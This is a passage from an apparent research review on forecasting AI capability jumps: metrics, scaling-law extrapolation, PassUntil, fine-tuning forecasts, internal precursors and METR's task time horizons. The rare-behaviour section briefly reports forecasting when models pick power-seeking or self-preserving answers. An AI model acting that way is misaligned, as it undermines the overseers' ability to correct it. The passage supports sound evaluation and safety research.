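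*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It says it is still unsettled which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. This is a fair reading of the evidence, because the mirage argument explains exact-match arithmetic well, but the experiments on seeds and checkpoints show abrupt learning that no change of metric removes.

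### When only complete success counts

For someone worried about harm, the cause of a jump may matter less than its size. A program with four correct functions and one that crashes does not run, and an attack that fails at its last step has not broken into the network. If the task in the table were a five-step attack, an attacker's chance of success would rise from 3% to 59%. Calling that jump a mirage would correctly describe how gradually the model learned but understate the danger. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds.

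The all-or-nothing score can also be too strict, because people can correct a model's mistakes. Suppose the user is able to repair any one faulty step out of five. The chance of success becomes

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

which is 19%, 53% and 92% for the three values of p in the table, instead of 3%, 17% and 59%. A test that marks only complete, unaided answers would underestimate what this user could do, especially while the model is still weak. The scoring rule should therefore follow the threat: complete success for an agent acting alone, and some allowance for repairs when a skilled person is using the model.

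Benchmark builders can use both metrics. The all-or-nothing score measures whether a model can do the dangerous task now. Partial credit shows whether the model is getting closer while that score is still near zero, which is why forecasts rely on smooth metrics. But partial credit has to be for steps that matter. If most of the points in a chemistry test are for listing equipment, a model can earn them without getting any closer to doing the difficult step.

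### Jumps from new techniques

A score can also jump without any change in a model's size when someone finds a better way to use or train the model. According to Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting did not beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems until models reached about 10²³ training FLOPs. Training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around the same 10²³ FLOPs. Training models to write down intermediate results when adding eight-digit numbers, by contrast, helped from about 40 million parameters.

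The formula for multi-step answers suggests why such techniques can have large effects. If writing out the working raises the chance of getting each of five steps right from 0.7 to 0.9, the same model's final score rises from 17% to 59%. The model size at which a technique starts to work can also change. Wei and colleagues mention that another team soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

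A graph of scores against model size or pre-training loss cannot show this kind of jump unless it has a separate line for each technique. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can improve results on MMLU and math word problems, but it happens after pre-training and so does not change the pre-training loss.

Reasoning training makes the gap larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes reasoning models as the product of large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, combined with search during answering. The survey associates this with a shift from following procedures to planning strategy. To measure how much of a jump comes from the new training, an evaluator would have to compare the same base model before and after it, with the same limit on computation during answering.

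Some techniques improve models already in use, as chain-of-thought prompting did with GPT-3. These gains are hard to catch early because there is no new release to prompt another round of testing. Evaluators therefore need to rerun the dangerous-capability tests on existing models whenever a technique produces a large gain elsewhere.

### Checking an observed jump

An evaluator who sees a score jump can start by rescoring the stored outputs, which requires no new runs. The evaluator should give partial credit for correct steps and, if the provider makes probabilities available, compare those of the right and wrong options. If the curve is smooth under a sensible alternative metric, the models had been improving steadily. The jump is still a warning if the harmful task requires every step to be right.

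Next, the evaluator should test the models on more questions, particularly the older models that scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.24% needs about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of getting even one right. With more questions, the evaluator can also break the score down by subject and format. If the whole gain comes from one type of question, or from answers that the marking software could not read before, the evaluator should narrow the claim accordingly.

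Repeated evaluation runs on the same items then show whether the difference exceeds chance variation, but not whether another training run would have produced the same model. Developers can investigate the second question with little compute by training several small models from different seeds, though the results may not carry over to the largest models.

Evaluators can test whether a change in elicitation caused a jump by running both models with both set-ups, as they would when comparing harnesses. Suppose the old model scored 10% with last year's prompts and tools, and the new one scores 60% with this year's. If the old model reaches 55% with the new prompts and tools, most of the jump came from the change in set-up, and anyone who has the old model can already use the ability. If the old model stays at 10%, the new model deserves most of the attention.

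Comparing neighbouring models comes last because it depends on which models exist. The two largest GPT-3 models in the arithmetic experiments differed 26-fold in size, so even a gradual improvement between them could look sudden. Intermediate sizes, checkpoints from the same training run and models from other families can fill the gap. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, data subsets and prompts, and if researchers can identify a mechanism. Researchers with access to the models' parameters can try to find what changed between two neighbouring models and test whether transferring it to the weaker one also transfers the ability, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Pythia.

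## Predicting a capability before it appears

The checks on an observed jump all come after it has happened. To predict a jump, an evaluator needs a measurement that changes in weaker models while they still lack the ability, and a rule for turning that change into a forecast. Researchers have tried success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, scores on other benchmarks, the effects of extra training, and signals inside the network. In much of this work, stronger models already had the ability when the researchers chose their method, so they could have tuned the method to a known answer.

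### Extrapolating from small training runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its pass rate on the HumanEval programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the relationship

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and E is the average over a group of problems. Suppose small models have a typical pass rate of 1%, and models with ten times the compute reach 10%. The negative logarithm has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3. If it halves again with every further tenfold increase, the pass rate will be 32% at 100 times the original compute and 56% at 1,000 times.

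OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The formula requires a measurable pass rate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This seriously limits the method for early warning, because a new dangerous ability is likely to involve problems that small models never solve. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On the Hindsight Neglect test, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's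 size, training compute or data.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the method to repeated attempts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It fits

−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^(α(k))

where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and E₀ is the part of the error that more compute would not remove. Replacing compute with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of training text gave a closer fit overall. But the model with the most compute still had a comparatively large error, and that end of the curve matters most to a forecaster.

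### Sampling until an answer passes

An ordinary test gives a score of zero both to a model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts and to a successor that solves it once in 5,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil to measure such differences. The tester samples answers to a question until r of them pass, where r is usually 1 or 2, then divides r by the number of attempts. The tester stops if nothing passes in about 100,000 attempts.

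The researchers trained two series of small models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the scores of models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to the curve

pass rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and used it to forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They fitted one curve to the average score, and then a separate curve to each question, because easy questions reach their maximum while hard ones have barely started to improve. For questions with too few successes, they used the loss on the correct answer to help with the forecast.

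| Test and training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from each question | Error of the question-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

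The abstract reports only the 0.05% error. The forecast for Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, was much less accurate, and the cruder method did better on that task. The forecasts also did not reach far ahead, because the largest model had only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. The researchers increased training text along with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size.

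A more worrying result came from eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, performance improved faster with model size than the usual curve predicts, so anyone extrapolating that curve would have predicted the ability too late. On the other three, the smallest models failed even with 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. Hu and colleagues show mathematically that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the usual curve, would produce the opposite pattern, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest that the model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one taking over as the model grows. Their evidence is that a curve with two mechanisms fits better, but this is weak support because that curve also has more adjustable parameters.

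PassUntil works only when guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option question, a guess is right 25% of the time, which hides small improvements. The method also needs cheap attempts and automatic marking. If an agent's attempt at a long hacking task cost $10, 100,000 attempts would cost $1 million. Results are also noisy when r, the number of successes the tester waits for, is very small. If the true pass rate is 0.1% and the tester stops at the first success, that success has about a one in ten chance of coming within 100 attempts, which would make the estimated rate at least ten times too high.

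### Predicting one test from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They collected each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first alone, which was close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80%.

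Within each family, that overall score rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, which is why a single graph of scores against compute looks so untidy. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted the score on a harder task from a model's three general scores S, using an S-shaped curve:

accuracy ≈ 1 − hσ(βᵀS + α)

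Here σ is the logistic function, h sets the height of the curve, and β and α are fitted constants.

Ruan and colleagues fitted this curve to 47 weaker models, each trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The curve predicted results far better than compute did on several of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On two arithmetic tasks, many weaker models were already almost perfect, so they cut the compute limit to a quarter to make the test harder. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held up, which is better evidence than a test on models they already had.

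The method also predicted results on two agent benchmarks, though the researchers held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. It predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models. Such predictions are useful for techniques that people have already tried on weaker models, but the method can't account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

In most of these tests, the inputs included the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks. An evaluator who has those scores already has the model, so the method mainly helps decide which expensive tests to run first. A true forecast has to predict the benchmark scores too. A developer can do this from the planned compute if the next model belongs to the same family, but an outsider rarely has the necessary information. The benchmarks must also still distinguish between the best models, and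 MMLU, which was in the original set, no longer does.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related approach that uses proxy tasks, simpler tests whose results correlate strongly with abilities that appear later. Both approaches assume that the correlation between tests will hold in stronger models, but a new training method can break that correlation.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

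When every available model still scores at chance, there is no upward trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) lets weaker models score above chance, and that with more examples, even weaker models do so. They used this pattern to estimate the point at which models would begin to score above chance without fine-tuning.

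They measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss L, and described its performance with a flat line that turns upwards at a loss of E:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the rise and A is the slope after it. The researchers fine-tuned many checkpoints of a model on different amounts of data D and fitted the movement of the turning point as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the expected turning point for a model without fine-tuning.

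Snell and colleagues tested the forecast on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters, nearly all still at the flat stage, and compared the forecast with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). They removed the strongest small checkpoints step by step to find out how early they could have made the forecast.

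| Benchmark | Compute of the first models past the turning point, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the 3.9 is less reliable than it looks. In a separate trial, Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 and APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the rise would begin 0.15 nats further on, which they converted to a model of about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this forecast because no larger Llama 2 existed. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats is a factor of between two and three in model size, which isn't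 small.

The method predicts where improvement begins, but not how quickly an ability becomes reliable. It also needs a training set for the task, so predicting a dangerous ability means deliberately teaching it to a model. A developer could do this on a secured copy, but few outsiders could. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and that the curve may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method.

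### Forecasting rare behaviour after release

A finished model can also produce outputs after release that never appeared in testing, because it receives far more queries. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 queries will almost certainly find none, but a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the risk by measuring how close each test query came to succeeding. For each query, they found the probability p that the model would produce the unwanted output, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Statistical theory about the largest values in a sample suggests that, at the top of the range, the score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

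log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

where ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to a much larger n.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 of the rest. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

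Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast which instructions from a business customer might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although those answers may not match how the model acts.

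Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers are likely to break that assumption by switching methods when one fails. The forecast is also of little use after release, because at a billion queries a day, users send another 100,000 in about nine seconds. A developer would need to make the forecast from internal tests or a limited trial, while it still had time to strengthen the safeguards.

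### How often the curves hold

These successes may give too favourable an impression, since researchers can choose the tasks and the curves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted task performance to pre-training loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as the models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to fit, or rose suddenly.

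The text used to measure the loss could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one collection seemed better when they measured the loss on ordinary text, and the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Small changes in the set-up had similar effects. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study only because that study's models were too similar in loss.

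The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may overcome some of these problems. Even so, the result means an evaluator can't assume a curve will hold for a new task just because it held for others. The evaluator should first set aside the strongest existing models, forecast their scores from the weaker ones, and give up on the curve if those forecasts fail.

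Multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the incorrect answers. Even if the probability of the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.40, as forecast, the model still answers incorrectly if the probability of the most attractive wrong option rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, for each question.

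More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that the link Du and colleagues identified between pre-training loss and ability also holds across changes in settings and architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. A developer can use the same data for its own small and large runs, but its loss-ability curve may not predict the next model's abilities if that model is trained on new data.

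### Precursors inside the network

Researchers who can see inside a model during training can also look for a component that forms before the ability does. The best-understood example is induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dalby" has appeared once, a model with this ability will expect "Dalby" the next time it reads "Mrs". Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that induction depends on two kinds of attention head working together. Previous-token heads, which link each token to the one before it, develop first. Induction heads in later layers then use their output to find what followed the earlier occurrence, and the ability itself arrives abruptly.

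*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used this sequence to make forecasts and scored them as warnings. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. An alarm that went off when a previous-token head reached a set strength came a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training up to that point. The order in which the runs set off the alarm almost matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

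A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation to three decimal places, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run its signal came after the event, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Researchers often report only a signal's correlation with an event, which would have made the two rules look equally good.

Howe also measured false alarms, which requires runs where the ability never appears. He made some by removing all repetition from the training text, so that the model had no reason to learn induction, and others by using a single-layer model, which can't support it. The precursor caused no false alarms in these runs. He then designed a second language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. In ten runs where induction could not form, the precursor still appeared and set off the alarm every time.

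Those false alarms disappeared when the rule also required some improvement in the model's behaviour at the same time as the internal signal. The combined rule gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs where the ability appeared. Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, so Howe's description of the rule as "certified" is too strong.

Howe also tested whether the forecasts would work on new runs. He first set a rule that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, then trained ten models with a different width and ten on a different version of the language. The event fell within the predicted interval in all ten of the first group and nine of the second. The interval was only 300 steps wide, while the events in the original runs were spread over 1,750 steps. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each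 step, made the time between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, so the rule would have failed. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which places the event at about 1.19 times the number of steps to the alarm, and this held in five further runs.

Howe, the paper's only author, ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card and registered his predictions in his own public repository. The paper covers one ability in tiny models, and other researchers had already worked out the mechanism behind that ability. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that frontier developers don't have many copies of a training run or versions in which the ability cannot form. The scoring method is easier to transfer than the signal. Any proposed early warning, whatever it measures, should be reported with its lead time and its false-alarm rate on deliberately misleading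 cases.

Human forecasters should meet the same standard. Google DeepMind included expert forecasters in its plans for an early warning system, and people can consider factors that no curve includes, such as a new training technique. But someone who predicts a breakthrough every year will eventually be right, so a fair record has to include the years in which nothing happened, along with the date and probability of each forecast.

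### How much notice each method could give

If training compute for the largest models keeps growing about fivefold a year, the distances in these experiments correspond roughly to the following periods.

| Method | Furthest reported test | Possible notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates from small runs | 1,000 times the compute | At least the length of the large training run |
| PassUntil | 2.6 times the compute | 7 months |
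| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | 5 to 11 months |
| Scores on other benchmarks | Stronger models with known scores | The time between cheap and expensive tests |
| Rare-behaviour forecasts | Up to 1,000 times the queries | The time between testing and release |
| Internal precursor | 15% of the training before the event | 2 weeks, if the ability takes 90 days of training to appear |

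The notice periods for PassUntil and fine-tuning are optimistic because they assume that results from small, older models hold for much larger ones, and that compute is the only source of progress. If better data and training methods doubled the yearly gain to the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute, the longest notice from fine-tuning would fall from 11 months to under eight.

Forecasts are most likely to be usable for programming and some hacking tasks, because software can mark thousands of attempts and small models sometimes succeed. A developer can extrapolate the small models' pass rates before starting a large training run, which leaves time to change the run or prepare safeguards. Fine-tuning is worth trying where small models always fail but good training examples exist. It could give a developer several months to write harder tests, though its errors are too large to predict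 exactly when a capability will appear.

Biology is much less suitable for these methods. Many of its tests are multiple-choice, experts have to mark the open-ended answers, and nobody can repeat a laboratory procedure 100,000 times to detect a tiny success rate. Long agent tasks are also hard to repeat many times. None of these methods has given advance warning of an ability that weaker models never show and that has no training examples or known precursor. To catch such an ability, a developer has to test the large model itself at short intervals during training and set the alarm level low enough to leave time to stop.

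## Tracking the length of task that models can complete

Since March 2025, METR has tracked the progress of AI agents with a single number, the time horizon, and a trend line that anyone can extend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will complete it, so that time can serve as a measure of the task's difficulty. METR's explanation was that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

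The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that holds its published estimates, says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up.

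### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from those fields. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person finishes in four hours, another in nine, and a third gives up, the length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times its own quality checkers took.

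METR then chooses a harness for the model on a small development set, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. After checking the runs for cheating and for token budgets that were too small, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

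h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

Suppose a model makes 24 runs at each of four task lengths, with these invented results.

| Human time | Successful runs | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 22 of 24 | 92% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 18 of 24 | 75% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 12 of 24 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6 of 24 | 25% | 24% |

The best fit has β = 0.57, a 50% horizon of 4.1 hours and an 80% horizon of only 45 minutes. Real models show gaps between the two horizons that are at least as large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models.

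A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always complete some of them and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

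### The trend and its starting date

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were at the frontier when they came out. The slope gives a doubling time. A doubling time of D days means the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) a year. METR published these estimates with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them for both suites.

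| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 197 days still include the original suite's estimates for the earliest models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the starting date chosen for the trend line. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. The trend since 2019 reaches a working month in July 2028, and the trend since 2024 reaches it in February 2027. The later starting date uses more relevant models but fewer of them, so one or two unusual releases can change the slope.

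The new task suite also made the published trend for models since 2023 steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the new figures as growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Extrapolating a straight line on a logarithmic plot cannot predict such a slowdown. METR defends the line on the grounds that an exponential trend fitted its 2025 data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and that it has seen no sign of growth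 levelling off.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the other 26.

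The improvement did not last long. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and explains that the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its horizon.

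To see how this happens in the invented example, suppose a stronger model succeeds in 24, 23 and 20 of its 24 runs at the three shorter lengths, and attempts the suite's only 16-hour task six times. Three successes on that task give a fitted horizon of about 15 hours and five give about 49 hours, so two extra successes on a single task more than triple the estimate. As with any small set of tasks, more runs would not help much. METR's intervals allow for this by resampling tasks and groups of related tasks as well as runs.

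When there are few failures, the result also depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Such a penalty usually flattens the curve, and for a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. In the example with three successes, reducing β from 0.86 to 0.60 would raise the horizon from 15 to about 27 hours with the same runs. A 20% correction is small compared with the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, but collecting more data would not have removed the error.

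By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the figure is best read as a lower limit. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as about four hours. The suite has more tasks around the length of an 80% horizon, so that measure can remain usable for longer, though it will eventually reach the same ceiling.

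Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may not finish. Estimating the times takes less work but adds another source of error. If METR's estimates for its longest tasks were all twice the true times, the horizons of the newest models could be too high by up to one doubling, which is three to six months of apparent progress.

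### Disputes over the people and the tasks

Critics have questioned the human times as well as the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark relies on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of its authors' peers. METR's FAQ describes the testers as skilled professionals, most of them from universities ranked in the world's top 100. That is evidence of their competence, but it doesn't address the complaint about their number or how METR found them. METR also accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an everyday job, because the testers start each task with little context. It suggests comparing a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or freelancer.

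Counting only successful attempts, by contrast, makes hard tasks look shorter, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up and be left out of the average. It is unclear how far these errors cancel. They matter for the trend if they grow with task length. If every human time were 50% too long, every horizon would be 50% too long and the doubling time would stay the same. But an error confined to the long tasks would change the slope, and those tasks have the fewest measured times.

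Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. Software marks every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole. The time horizons METR measures also differ greatly between subjects, although their growth looks similar. Everyday work is harder still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete only 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

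These limits weaken claims about jobs more than they weaken a warning about hacking. Software can check whether an attacker's program got into a network, much as it checks METR's tasks. However, a clumsy attempt on a real target can alert the defenders, so a model's time horizon on tasks where mistakes matter less will tend to overstate how long an attack it could carry out undetected.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was an early critic of how people used the chart. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he allowed that some of it made sense but warned that an intriguing graph need not mean very much. The discussion of his *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes a more specific objection to the 50% success threshold. A researcher who checks every result can keep only the successes, but a company that sends results straight to customers may need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. METR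 replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are close to each other. This reply defends the rate of growth but doesn't give a company a level of reliability to plan with.

A more basic objection, made in the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. Going from one hour to two and going from eight hours to 16 are both doublings, but there is no independent way to show that they are equally large gains in ability. A bend in METR's line may therefore reflect how difficulty rises with task length rather than faster progress. The objection has less force when someone names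 an event in advance, such as a model completing a 16-hour intrusion, because an evaluator can date that event without knowing how large a step it was.

### The November 2026 update

METR's most recent assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), tries to address both the shortage of long tasks and the narrow choice of work. It covers public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

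Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's main changes were to add tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially on tasks whose results software can verify, but the models are weaker where the work depends on judgement.

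In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit the way developers train these models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to provide when the training can check whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, and much harder to provide when someone has to decide whether a research direction is promising.

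The evaluation-design results also show signs of improvement. A year earlier, METR rated such work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can be close to acceptable and still be of no use to the people who would have to run it. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero throughout, just as an exact-match score can hide steady progress. The graded rating is therefore more useful than the count for early warning, provided that the raters apply the same standard each year and do not know which model wrote each design.

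It is too soon to extrapolate a trend from these ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the study of agents' logs with Kirgis, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work. A forecaster who extrapolated only from verifiable tasks might predict automated AI research too early. But waiting for models to produce useful designs might give no warning, because the number of such designs would change only once models had the ability.

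### A separate horizon for hacking

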